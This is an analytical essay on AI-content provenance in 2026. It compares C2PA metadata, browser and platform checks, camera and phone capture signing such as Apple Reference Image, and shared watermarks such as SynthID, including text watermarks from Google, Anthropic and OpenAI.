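Google started with Search. Richardson (2024), in *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA*, announced that the company would validate C2PA metadata against the coalition's trust list in Search and in advertising. Search shows the metadata under "About this image", a panel of background information. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Supports C2PA Metadata For About This Image Feature* reports that the tool that created the metadata must use C2PA version 2.1 or later and have a certificate from an authority on the trust list.

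The larger step came in May 2026, when Google announced in *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) that users could verify videos from its new Omni model through the Gemini app, Gemini in Chrome and Search. Reports from that week differ on which marks the new checks could read. 9to5Google described the checks in Search as relying on C2PA metadata from the first day. Engadget's *Google's Circle to Search feature can tell you if an image was AI-generated* reported that C2PA support would start in the Gemini app and reach Chrome and Search in the "coming months". Indicator's journalist found that Gemini in Chrome could now check for SynthID but not yet for C2PA metadata, which supports Engadget's account, at least for Chrome.

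Google's help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, lists Content Credentials checks as available only on Gemini's website and in its Android app, with the iPhone app to follow. Chrome therefore seems to have the watermark check but not the metadata check, though Google announced them together.

Chrome does not check for watermarks when it displays a page, so someone who watches the flood clip sees no warning unless they open the Gemini assistant and ask. Google began offering that assistant to desktop users in Britain only in July 2026, according to Dsilva (2026), in *We're expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K*. Google's own tools also differ in what they recognise. Gemini finds SynthID only in the output of Google's generators, according to the help page, while the public detector site that Google opened in October also covers OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

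### Other browsers, and extensions

Other browser makers have committed to less. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, discussed the subject in September 2024. According to the minutes, W3C's *Content Authenticity and the Web* (2024), one participant suggested that C2PA might not suit the purpose, and another was unsure how much interest browser makers would have. A nine-month series of online workshops followed in 2025, and staff from Chrome and Mozilla attended the session on C2PA, according to IPTC. The closing report, W3C's *Authentic Web workshop* (2025), proposes that browsers support trust lists from C2PA, IPTC and others, ideally with an indicator like the padlock in the address bar. It also lists finding out what browser makers want as remaining work.

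Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has been the most openly doubtful browser maker. Tantek Çelik, its representative at W3C, urged workshop participants to stay sceptical and read about the "politician's syllogism": something must be done, this is something, therefore this must be done. Apple and Microsoft have said little in public about building a check into Safari or Edge, although Microsoft helped found C2PA.

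Extensions, small programs that users add to a browser, fill part of the gap. Adobe released one for Chrome in 2024 that shows Content Credentials on sites that do not display them. The blog post *More C2PA* (2025) counted at least two other companies' validators by June 2025, including one from Digimarc, a watermarking company. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) tested Digimarc's validator for two weeks and found it mostly useless, because C2PA's disjointed rollout had left so little for it to read. Generators have signed far more files since then, so the same test might go better now. But people who install a validator are already suspicious of what they see, so the flood clip probably would not fool them anyway.

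### Who decides which signers count

A browser that put a tick beside a photograph would need a rule for whose signatures to accept. C2PA offers one in its trust list and another in its Conforming Products List, which covers products that have passed its conformance programme. The public can search these products in a directory called the Conformance Explorer, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*.

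Once a product has passed, an authority on the trust list can issue it a signing certificate. The authority can later revoke that certificate, for instance if someone steals the private key. C2PA can also remove the authority itself, and then no product it certified would have a trusted signature. The companies on C2PA's steering committee make many of the products on these lists. Hanna (2026) reports in *Introducing Credentio* that Google alone has nearly 40 conforming products.

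Companies that use the lists still set their own conditions. "About this image" in Google Search accepts version 2.1 and checks only the certificate authority. Gemini requires version 2.2 and a product on the Conforming Products List, and may report anything else as invalid. Unless Google has tightened the rule in Search, the same photograph could pass in one Google product and fail in another.

Browser makers could go further and keep their own lists of trusted signers, as several already do for the certificates that identify websites. They could then drop a careless signer without waiting for C2PA, and accept signers that C2PA leaves out. IPTC, for example, runs a separate list of verified news publishers that sign their work with C2PA certificates. But a photograph might then count as trusted in Chrome and unrecognised in Firefox, and signers would have to satisfy each browser separately.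 Google would also be judging the signatures of companies that compete with its own image generators.

### What recognition costs a small publisher or toolmaker

A local newspaper can get a trusted record on its photographs by editing them in conforming software, but the record identifies the software rather than the newspaper. To sign in its own name, the paper needs its own certificate and a place on a list such as IPTC's, and readers benefit only if their browser accepts that list.

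W3C's workshops also considered a much cheaper method, trust.txt, in which a publisher puts a plain text file on its website listing its memberships and social media accounts. This could help expose a fake account using the publisher's name, but it carries no information about individual photographs. In the 2024 discussion, News Corp's representative said that publishers in the United States had been sceptical because trust.txt shows only that other organisations vouch for a publisher.

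Independent developers can get the code for free. In August 2026 Google released Credentio, the library used in its own conforming products. Hanna says those products have produced tens of billions of files. Recognition is harder to get, because the developer has to pass the conformance programme and keep a private key secret. Anyone can alter an open-source editing program and rebuild it, so a key shipped inside the program would soon be worthless. The developer could keep the key on a server that signs for the program, but then a volunteer project has to pay for the server and protect it.

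World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that the mere absence of C2PA metadata can count against a file. Youngjune Kim's proposal to Firefox's developers, *A Call to Action for the Open Web*, would build that effect into the browser with four address-bar symbols, for human work, mixed work, AI work and unverified origin. Most of the web would be marked as unverified, including nearly every genuine photograph taken before cameras could sign their images. The symbol for human work would also overstate the evidence, because no signature can prove that a human did the work.

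### Automatic checks favour metadata

A check like the browser's padlock would run automatically on every picture. Signed metadata suits this much better than a watermark does, because a browser can validate a manifest entirely on the viewer's computer, using only public keys and lists.

A browser needs Google's detector to find a SynthID watermark. If Google kept the detector on its servers, the browser would have to send it every picture the user viewed. If Google put the detector inside the browser, a forger could run it repeatedly, altering an image slightly each time until the detector no longer found the mark. Google currently restricts access to the detector. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini allows about ten image checks in 24 hours and that the terms of the public detector site ban bulk checking by software. Computing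 costs may partly explain these limits, but a company protecting its detector would set the same ones.

Browsers could help either standard prevail. Built-in automatic checks would favour C2PA. Google has instead shipped an assistant that answers questions, which favours the watermark.

### Files that arrive without their records

A browser that checks metadata automatically gets only the copy that the platform serves, which has usually lost its manifest, whereas the platform reads the file when the user uploads it. Under the coverage formula with the earlier invented values, 56% of AI posts reach the platform with a mark and 27% end up with a plain label. If a browser read and displayed every mark that reached it, it would label 56% × *s* of AI posts, where *s* is the share of marks that survive the platform's processing. That exceeds the platform's 27% only if *s* is above 0.48. If a tenth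 of manifests survived, the browser would label under 6% of AI posts. If nine-tenths of watermarks survived, it would label 50%, but a browser cannot easily check watermarks by itself.

Supporters of this view answer that a browser could use a soft binding to recover the lost manifest. If the soft binding is a watermark, the browser would again face the difficulty of running watermark detectors, which a fingerprint would avoid. Gemini does not even read metadata stored away from the file, according to Google's help page.

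The other answer is that hosts can stop stripping the metadata. Cloudflare, which delivers and resizes images for many websites, added an option in February 2025 that preserves Content Credentials. When Cloudflare resizes a picture, it records the change and signs the new entry. Customers have to switch the option on, and they have little reason to do so while their readers' browsers don't display the credentials. A visible symbol in Chrome would give them a reason, much as browser warnings helped move websites to encrypted connections. News sites, shops and government departments might plausibly change this way. The account is less convincing for social media platforms, which already know how to preserve metadata and mostly choose not to.

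### Checks that nobody starts

Google's usage figures are small compared with the amount of media in circulation. Rijo reports that people had used verification in the Gemini app 50 million times by May 2026, when SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos. That is at most one check for every 2,000 marked items. By October, Google was counting a million requests a day. In the study by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the median deepfake had 160,000 views, so a day's checks roughly equal the views of six such posts.

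Use is growing, however. The check became widely available in late 2025, according to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. Fifty million checks over about six months is under 300,000 a day, so the daily rate had more than tripled by October, though the October figure may include products that the earlier one left out. A single check can also inform many people if a journalist publishes the result. Indicator gives its paying members a ready-made prompt for checking images for SynthID with Gemini in Chrome.

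Viewers may not need to start a check if the result is already on the page. In W3C's 2024 discussion, one participant asked how many people ever inspect a website's security certificate, and said that friends would not understand the question. Browsers still protect those friends by inspecting certificates for them. The BBC's representative described something similar for media. A drop-down under some video clips lists the checks the BBC's journalists made, and C2PA binds this information to the clip. In the BBC's research, this increased users' trust. The BBC had tested it only on its own site, where readers may already trust the publisher, so a browser maker would need evidence from unfamiliar sites before relying on it.

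### Viewing inside apps

People mostly watch short videos in the Instagram, TikTok and YouTube apps rather than in a browser, so even an excellent automatic check in Chrome or Safari would not run there. For social media, this may be a more serious problem than the stripping of marks from files, because no change to a file format can solve it.

Google's best reply is Circle to Search, a gesture on Android phones that searches whatever is on the screen. Since May 2026, someone who doubts the flood clip can pause it in any app, circle the picture and ask whether AI made it. The search uses an image of the screen, which doesn't include the clip's manifest, so the answer depends on the watermark. The viewer still has to ask. The gesture works inside other companies' apps only because it is part of the phone's software, so whoever controls that software can offer checks in places a browser can't.

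## The view that camera and phone makers decide

Apple, Google and Samsung write the software on which billions of people watch video, and they make the cameras that many of those people film with. They therefore control how these cameras record genuine footage, and could build a check into the software that plays video.

The argument for this view rests on people's motives for keeping or removing marks. Marks on AI-generated media work only if every generator adds them and nobody removes them, and people who want to deceive have the most reason to remove them. Someone who films genuine footage wants to keep its signature, and a forger gains little by deleting it. To deceive anyone, the forger has to obtain a false signature, and the device maker can lock the signing key inside the hardware.

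Spotting fakes by eye or by classifier may also get harder. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, describes an arms race in which any tool that recognises the features of a fake can probably help erase them. Better generators don't weaken a signature, because checking it doesn't involve judging how the picture looks.

People who document abuses wanted cameras to help prove that footage is real long before generative AI. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group of software developers, began building their own capture tools fifteen years ago, after many claims that real footage from places such as Syria was fake. They argued that every camera should have a "proof mode", and talked to Apple about it in 2016 or 2017. According to Poynter, a journalism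 institute, human rights investigators have since tested cryptographic methods on evidence of war crimes.

An independent app signs whatever picture the operating system gives it, so if someone has tampered with the operating system to swap in a different picture, the app will sign that one. Only a device maker can fix this, by having the sensor sign the picture before any other software handles it.

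### Cameras first, then phones

Leica and Nikon began working on C2PA support in 2022, and Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first camera sold with it. Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel, and Canon has also adopted the standard. IPTC (2025) describes a later BBC trial of a pre-release Sony camcorder, the PXW-Z300, as one of the first tests of C2PA with video. Most of these cameras are expensive and sell mainly to professionals and keen amateurs, so even complete adoption would cover a small share of the world's pictures.

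Phones could cover far more photos. Google began building C2PA into its phone cameras in 2025, as Women's Agenda's *Phones could soon prove photos are real* notes. Google's Pixel 10 signs every photo taken with the standard camera app. Samsung had added C2PA to the Galaxy S25 earlier that year, but only for pictures edited with AI.

If a picture from a Galaxy S25 arrives without a record, the viewer can't tell whether it is an untouched photo or an AI edit whose record was lost. A Pixel 10 attaches a record to untouched photos too. PetaPixel called Samsung's approach backward, because if every real photo had a signature, nobody would need to prove that a picture was AI-made. Samsung's approach does at least disclose AI edits without attaching a record to every photo.

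PetaPixel's writer asked every camera manufacturer why support was spreading so slowly. Many were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in 2025. Soon afterwards, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. The Z6III's multiple-exposure function can lay a new shot over an existing file on the memory card. Horshack used a file from a camera without C2PA as the first layer, and the Z6III signed the combined picture as its own. If the second exposure is almost black, the result is essentially the first picture.

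The fault was in the camera's software, which signed a picture without checking where all of it came from. Horshack did not have to steal a key or break any cryptography. The signature was genuine and the hash matched, so a validator checking them would have found nothing wrong.

In September 2025 Nikon suspended the service that issued the certificates and then revoked every certificate it had issued. It could not cancel only the forgeries because validators could not distinguish them from honest pictures, so photographers who had used the feature properly lost their proof as well. The response shows that the trust model can recover from a failure, but only for viewers whose software checks for revocation, and only after somebody reports the failure. Horshack published this flaw, which a forger would not have done.

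### How Apple Reference Image works

Apple's system avoids this kind of failure by signing earlier. Apple (2026) published the design on 15 September, six days after announcing the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, the only phones that can capture a Reference Image.

When a sensor is first switched on in the factory, it generates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key never leaves the sensor, and Apple certifies the public one, according to Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch.

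The photographer has to choose Reference mode in the Camera app. The sensor then restarts in a state where its firmware cannot alter the picture. When the photographer presses the shutter, the sensor signs the raw pixel values before the rest of the phone receives them. The Secure Enclave, the iPhone's security processor, separately signs a few values that the sensor doesn't produce, such as focal length and the limits of any digital zoom.

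Apple dates photos with its own signed time stamps rather than the phone's clock. The phone requests a time stamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest, then requests another after taking a photo. If a witness photographs a flood at 14:15, with time stamps from 14:07 and 14:16, the picture provably dates from those nine minutes. If the flood has knocked out the network and the phone reconnects only at 20:00, the window stretches to almost six hours.

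Apple calls the signed bundle a secure digital negative. It stays on the phone until the owner chooses to develop it, which sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff can't see the data they process. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check both signatures, confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same iPhone, and process the raw data into a JPEG. Apple then signs the JPEG with both the established RSA-3072 scheme and the newer ML-DSA-87, which is meant to resist quantum computers.

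Tsai (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*, a blog post about the launch, did not understand why the processing had to happen in the cloud. Raw sensor data isn't a viewable picture, so software has to work out full colour for every pixel, adjust the tones and compress the result. If the phone did this, the viewer would have to trust the phone's software again. That would be a real weakness, because phones can be jailbroken. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* ran beside news that the iPhone Duo, Apple's folding phone, had been jailbroken on launch day. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, notes that Apple says outside experts can examine the software its servers run.

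The owner gets an ordinary photo, which they can edit, and a Reference Image that shows what the sensor recorded. The Photos app displays them side by side, and Apple is giving other developers programming interfaces to display Reference Images in their apps on iPhones, iPads and Macs. The phone deletes the negative 30 days after development unless the owner saves it. Anyone who expects a dispute has good reason to save it, because without it the proof depends entirely on Apple's signature.

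### Apple's limits at launch, and its break with C2PA

The feature works only for photographs taken with the main camera, so it could not have authenticated a video of a real flood. The cheapest iPhone that has it costs $1,199. Apple did not offer it in China at launch, citing regulatory requirements. In the EU, iPhone 18 Pro owners could not capture Reference Images at launch either, although people there could develop and view them. MacRumors reported no reason for the EU restriction.

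Apple's published design does not use C2PA. Apple argues that systems based on C2PA attach their records after capture, that a compromise anywhere in the editing chain can defeat them without the viewer knowing, and that they can tie a picture to an identifiable device or person. The point about editing chains is fair, since viewers of an edited file have to trust the editing app. The privacy criticism applies to some C2PA cameras more than others. Google designed the Pixel 10 to use a new key and certificate for each picture, so that strangers can't link two photos through their signatures.

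PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a 'This Is Real' Button in iOS 27*, written before the launch, warned that Apple could create a system that does not work with other companies' cameras. A C2PA manifest can list a Reference Image as an ingredient, so a newspaper could include one in its own signed record. But a C2PA validator could not evaluate Apple's signature unless somebody added support for it.

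This split complicates the view that device makers decide. Apple didn't need permission from C2PA, a platform or a government to launch its own format, which is evidence that device makers have power. But if each maker chooses its own format, readers could need one check for a Pixel photo and another for an iPhone photo. Although Apple rejected the common standard for genuine photos, it plans to add a rival's watermark, Google's SynthID, to most images edited with its AI tools.

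### From the camera to the news site

Capture authentication should appear first in news photographs, since publishers have a clear interest in proving that their pictures are real. The Metawatch project fetches images from websites and checks their metadata. Its results page, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a C2PA manifest on 1 July 2026. Thirteen were valid, one file had been changed after it was signed, and one had an expired certificate.

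None of the listed signatures came from a camera maker. OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva, a design company, two. A camera may have signed one of the Adobe files first, since Metawatch lists only the latest signer.

If the sample were random, finding no camera maker's signature in 6,845 images would put the true share below about 0.04%, or one image in 2,300, with 95% confidence. But IPTC does not explain on its results page how the project chooses its sites. Four of the 15 signed images came from IPTC's own website, and the rest came from sites in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Mauritania, Chad, Cameroon, Japan and Nepal. On 19 May, Metawatch had found four signed images, or 0.09%. About five additional sites could explain the rise, because no site apart from IPTC's had more than two signed images in July.

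Ordinary newsroom work explains part of the gap. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out that photo editors crop pictures to fit a layout, correct exposure and add captions. These edits don't misrepresent the scene, but they change the file's hash, so a single program without C2PA support can break the chain of manifests.

Under Apple's approach, the Reference Image stays unedited and the newspaper edits the ordinary photo, so readers could compare the two. The newsroom doesn't have to upgrade every tool, but it still has to publish the second file, and if a platform re-encodes that file, it will no longer match Apple's signature. Apple could show Reference Images in its own browser and apps without anyone's help, but it can't make Instagram or a newspaper's website deliver them intact.

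### Photographing a screen

A forger could pause the AI-made flood clip on a good monitor and photograph it with an iPhone 18 Pro in Reference mode. Apple would sign the photo, and every statement in the signature would be correct because the sensor did record the light that reached it, but the picture would still show a flood that never happened. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) lists this among the objections that developers raised on Hacker News and Reddit.

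As a second safeguard, Apple uses an AI model to compare the raw data with the physical characteristics expected of its sensors and give each picture a confidence score. Apple can revoke a single image, or every image from one sensor if its pictures drift too far from what the hardware should produce. This lets Apple revoke images much more selectively than Nikon could. But the model is in effect a detection classifier, so it can make mistakes, and Apple keeps its workings private. A photo of a screen also comes from a real sensor, so the model would need to look for signs of a screen as well. Gregory found nothing in Apple's technical paper about whether it does, although other capture apps have checked for this for some time.

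Sony's Camera Verify system deals more directly with photos taken of a screen. It stores 3D depth data with the C2PA signature when the photographer presses the shutter, according to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*. A monitor is flat, while a flooded station has pillars, walls and water at different distances. The check should work best for close scenes. A flooded valley seen from a hilltop has little measurable depth, so a photo of it may be hard to distinguish from a photo of a screen.

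### Waiting for new phones

Device makers can add a sensor key only to new hardware, so adoption depends on how quickly people replace their phones. Suppose people replace a quarter of all phones each year and a fifth of new phones can sign photos at the sensor. After one year, 5% of phones in use can do so. After four years the share reaches 20%, and it stays there unless more models gain the feature. If owners then have to choose a special mode and do so for one photo in a hundred, only 0.2% of photos will be signed.

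Supporters can reply that nobody needs proof for most photos, and that a news agency, an insurer or a human rights investigator can buy a device that signs the pictures people are likely to dispute. Canon and Reuters have already piloted a system for photojournalists. This approach works less well for sudden events than for planned photography, because bystanders film with whatever phone they have, and an iPhone owner has to switch to Reference mode before taking the picture. To speed up adoption, California has passed a law requiring makers of new devices to offer signing from 2028.

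### Witnesses and unsigned photos

A signature that helps a witness prove what happened could also help a government find the witness. Apple has put more work than most companies into preventing this. Every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature, the system doesn't need a location, and Apple says no outsider can tell whether two images came from the same phone. The developers InfoQ cites objected that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple can revoke all the photos from one sensor, so its system must have some way to link them, and photographers have to trust that nobody else can use it.

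If a photographer blurs a protester's face in the ordinary photo, the Reference Image still shows the face. The photographer can keep the Reference Image private, but then has no proof for the blurred version. C2PA handles this case better, because an editing app can sign the blurred picture along with a record of the edit.

People whose pictures were never signed may face the greatest risk. WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) warned that demands to "prove it's true" could be turned against vulnerable people. PetaPixel's ideal, in which nobody trusts a picture without a C2PA record, would create that demand.

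How much a missing signature should count depends on how many genuine photos have one. If *g* is the share of genuine photos that reach viewers with a signature, and fakes never have one, then a missing signature multiplies the odds that a photo is fake by

1 ÷ (1 − *g*).

At the 0.22% signing rate that Metawatch found, a missing signature barely changes the odds that a photo is fake. If 1% of photos are fake and half of genuine ones are signed, an unsigned photo has a 2% chance of being fake. If 95% of genuine photos are signed, the chance rises to 17%. Even then, most unsigned photos would be genuine, and many would come from people with old phones or people who had removed the record for their own safety.

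Platforms could say nothing about unsigned photos, as Mosseri's plan would allow, though viewers might still distrust them. Apple's decision to make Reference mode optional also helps keep unsigned photos from looking suspicious. As long as most iPhone photos have no Reference Image, viewers can infer almost nothing from the lack of one about whether a photo is real. Signing every photo by default would make signatures more common, but unsigned photos would look more suspicious.

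## The view that AI developers decide by sharing a watermark

Cameras can sign genuine photos only after people buy new phones, and as more photos carry signatures, unsigned ones look more suspicious. AI developers can avoid both problems by watermarking generated files instead. They can add the watermark by changing software on their own servers, and every file their customers generate afterwards will contain it. Photos from old phones will look no more suspicious than before.

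The strongest case for this view is that few companies have to agree, because a handful of developers make the tools behind most synthetic media. If they all embed the same durable mark, platforms and browsers can look for one signal instead of dozens. The mark also survives much of the re-encoding and screenshotting that destroys metadata. A shared watermark could raise three of the four factors in the coverage formula. If developers marked 95% of AI posts, 95% of the marks survived, and platforms read 90% of those because reading had become easy, coverage would rise from the 27% given by the earlier invented values to 65%, even if platforms displayed labels no more plainly than before.

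Agreement among a few companies may not be enough to settle the standard. Of the ten popular tools in the September audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, at least five (Adobe, CapCut, Grok, Luma and Runway) come from companies that have not adopted the leading watermark, Google's SynthID, in any form its public detector can read. The audit counted each tool equally, and Google's and OpenAI's tools may still produce more files than the other eight combined. But The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that many of the remaining toolmakers have little incentive to adopt any mark, and models that people run on their own computers usually add none.

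### How SynthID spread beyond Google

DeepMind released SynthID on 29 August 2023 as a test for some cloud customers who used the image generator Imagen, according to Rijo. Google had marked 10 billion items by May 2025, when it announced a detection site for selected testers in *SynthID Detector*. The total reached 20 billion late that year, when the Gemini app began checking for the watermark, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. It reached 100 billion in May 2026. By October it was more than 180 billion, according to the Google figure relayed in gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

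Those figures imply about 250 million new marks a day in the year to May 2026 and about 570 million a day since then. The rates are rough, because Google has sometimes counted "pieces of content" and sometimes images and videos. They also measure what people generate, and many of those pictures are probably never saved or shared.

Nvidia, the chipmaker, became the first outside partner in 2025, with video from its Cosmos models. OpenAI followed on 19 May 2026 with images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. It added audio on 31 July. According to daily.dev, Google also named Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, in its May 2026 announcements.

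OpenAI's decision to adopt SynthID, a competitor's watermark, is the best evidence that developers can settle on a common mark without anyone forcing them to use that particular one. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists several alternatives OpenAI already had: the Content Credentials it had attached to images since 2024, a visible watermark on Sora videos, an audio watermark for Voice Engine, and a classifier for its own images that it tried out in 2024. OpenAI gave a technical reason for adopting SynthID, which is that it can preserve a signal after a screenshot or a format change has removed the Content Credentials.

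Announcements of SynthID support have come before working support. In October, Google's public detector recognised marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. ElevenLabs was not among them, five months after Google had named it as an adopter. Apple's support was due "soon", according to Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*. OpenAI had announced SynthID only for images and audio, so a flood clip made with its video model might have no SynthID mark in its frames.

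### What the public detector can tell

Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The change addressed more than a year of complaints about restricted access. The Substack writer mvidmar had called the detector "the verifier you can't use" because Google admitted only journalists, researchers and media professionals from a waiting list.

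The user signs in, uploads an image, video or audio file, and learns whether the detector found a watermark. For video and audio, the site also flags the segments that carry one. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, asked Google about checking a file without an account, and a representative replied that users can log in only through Google, Apple or OpenAI.

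Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours, according to Rijo. The signature could help Google notice someone uploading slightly different versions of one picture to find out which changes defeat the detector. The ban on bulk checking by software serves the same purpose, but it also prevents honest researchers from checking large collections, such as the 10,722 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected.

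A clean result has several possible explanations. The file may be genuine, it may come from a company that does not use SynthID, it may be older than its maker's adoption of the mark, or heavy editing may have destroyed the signal. How much the result should change someone's mind depends on *c*, the share of AI-made files in which the detector finds a mark. Leaving aside the rare false alarms, a clean result multiplies the odds that a file is AI-made by

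1 − *c*.

Suppose a viewer thinks the flood clip is as likely to be fake as real. If the detector catches 60% of AI-made clips, a clean result lowers the chance that the clip is fake from 50% to 29%. But someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark. For such clips, *c* is close to zero, so the viewer learns almost nothing from a clean result.

A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one, though Google concedes that the detector can, very rarely, find a watermark in a file that never had one. A real photograph can also test positive if someone retouched it with Gemini, because Google watermarks edited images as well as generated ones.

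### Why the owner keeps the detector

A C2PA public key lets anyone check a signature but not produce one, so letting everyone verify signatures does not make C2PA less secure.

Sharing the means to detect a watermark can also help people forge or remove it. In the text version of Google's SynthID, the same key steers the choice of words and detects the pattern, so anyone with the key to check a text could also write text that passes as the company's. i-SCOOP notes that developers who use the open-source version should therefore store its configuration securely. For images, unlimited access to the detector would let a forger erase marks by trial and error.

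Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attaches Content Credentials to the image files Claude produces, and any tool that supports C2PA can read them. It also hides a watermark in Claude's text, and only Anthropic and the organisations it admits to a private preview can detect it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

Developers that share a watermarking technology can still keep separate detectors. Google and OpenAI both use SynthID, but Gemini recognises only Google's marks and OpenAI's checking tool recognises only OpenAI's. The strongest case for this view assumes a single signal that any distributor can read, but so far the companies have built related marks, and a distributor needs permission to read each one.

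A platform that wants to scan uploads for SynthID has to go to Google. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* reported that Google was withholding a public interface, partly to avoid showing bad actors how to evade the mark, and planned a controlled one for trusted partners. Google's cloud business has since begun launching a detection service that covers its own models and other widely used ones. SecurityBrief lists sorting feeds, preventing insurance fraud and fact-checking among its uses. If Meta bought the service, it would rely on Google, which owns YouTube, to identify AI-generated posts on Instagram.

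### If Google changed its terms

OpenAI's announcement of the partnership gives no licensing terms. Google could in principle charge more for detection, restrict it again, or stop supporting a partner's mark. In 2026 Google instead opened the detector and added other companies' marks, but it decided when to do so.

A partner that fell out with Google could put another watermark in new files and keep signing them with C2PA, but it could not change the files already in circulation. If Google switched off its detectors, 180 billion watermarks could become unreadable to nearly everyone. By contrast, anyone with the published specification, the signer's certificate and a copy of the trust list can still check a time-stamped C2PA manifest, even if the company that signed it has closed.

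Google could remove this dependence by publishing the detector, but that would make the watermark less secure. If an attack needed 1,000 attempts to erase the mark from one picture, a forger with one account would need 100 days at the Gemini app's limit of ten checks a day. With a copy of the detector that runs ten checks a second, the forger would need less than two minutes. The forger could also add faint noise to real footage of a flood until the detector classified it as AI-made.

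A second option is to publish the method and let each company keep its own secret key, as Google did when it released the code for SynthID's text version. Adopters then don't depend on Google's goodwill. But each key needs its own detector, so anyone testing a document for a watermark has to check with each company separately.

Developers could also hand their detectors to an independent body that runs all of them through one website. That would protect the public from any single company's change of policy, but it would also put every secret in one place, and rivals would have to trust the body guarding them. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that making provenance techniques work together still required significant effort and cooperation.

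### Meta, ByteDance and Nvidia's other detector

Some large developers have kept their own marks. Meta puts a watermark called Content Seal in material from its tools, including its new image model, Muse Image. It released a public scanner for the watermark in summer 2026. The EBU reports that Reuters tested the scanner in July and found it missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

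ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has a preview site that checks for content from TikTok, the editing app CapCut and three of its other tools. The site looks for both C2PA metadata and invisible watermarks.

Nvidia has hedged by putting SynthID in its own output and also developing a way to detect AI-generated video without a watermark. In 2026 it introduced a detector for broadcasters and news agencies that looks for statistical traces of AI generation. The detector makes commercial sense only if Nvidia expects plenty of AI-generated video to be unmarked. The EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version.

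Someone with a suspicious clip might therefore have to try Google's site, then Meta's, then ByteDance's. OpenAI's verification tool accepts images, audio and PDFs but not video, and the EBU has seen journalists upload screenshots from videos instead.

These developers have come closest to agreeing on C2PA, the format that platforms can most easily strip. InfoQ (2026) reported that AI providers had converged on it for images, audio and video, and that Google, OpenAI and Meta also added watermarks of different kinds. Anthropic adds Content Credentials to its image files but no watermark.

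### Developer or distributor?

Google makes popular generators and owns SynthID, the leading watermark. It also owns Chrome, Search, Android and YouTube, so SynthID's growth could reflect either Google's power as an AI developer or its ability to offer a detector to billions of people.

The timing fits the second explanation. OpenAI announced that it would use SynthID in the same week that Google began adding SynthID checks to Search and Chrome. A watermark is more useful to a developer if the software people use checks for it, and no other AI company could offer checks in as much of that software.

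But OpenAI did not get that reach, because Google has not extended Gemini's check to its partners' marks. Five months after OpenAI joined, viewers had to visit OpenAI's site or Google's separate detector to check an OpenAI image. OpenAI may have expected Google to extend the built-in checks later, but given what has happened so far, its choice is easier to explain as a way to get a good watermark without building one.

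The choices of Meta and ByteDance suggest that distribution matters more. Both have kept their own watermarks, which they can detect in the feeds they own. OpenAI, Nvidia and ElevenLabs have no comparable feed and adopted Google's watermark, SynthID. Apple fits this pattern less well, because it controls more than a billion devices and has still agreed to use SynthID.

A better test would be whether distributors that Google doesn't own start labeling posts because they contain SynthID. Instagram, TikTok and X did not mention SynthID in the descriptions that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined of how they detect AI-generated media. YouTube's failure to label an OpenAI video in the same audit is weak evidence either way, since OpenAI had not announced SynthID for video.

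AI developers have shown that they can put one company's watermark into a rival's files. But Google still owns nearly all the places where an ordinary viewer might see the result of a watermark check, and the checks there mainly cover Google's own output.

### Watermarks in text

Text is a case where developers adopt watermarks even though almost no distributors read them. Google has marked text in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would mark theirs. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Anthropic uses a version of SynthID's text method with its own key. Neither company's detector can read the other's mark. Anthropic lists 19 Claude models that support the watermark, though on six older ones it may fail if a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

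OpenAI chose a different method, textGrain, in October. It is adding the mark to ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union, and API customers anywhere can switch it on. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. An essay written with ChatGPT in Toronto may therefore have no watermark, while one written with Claude does.

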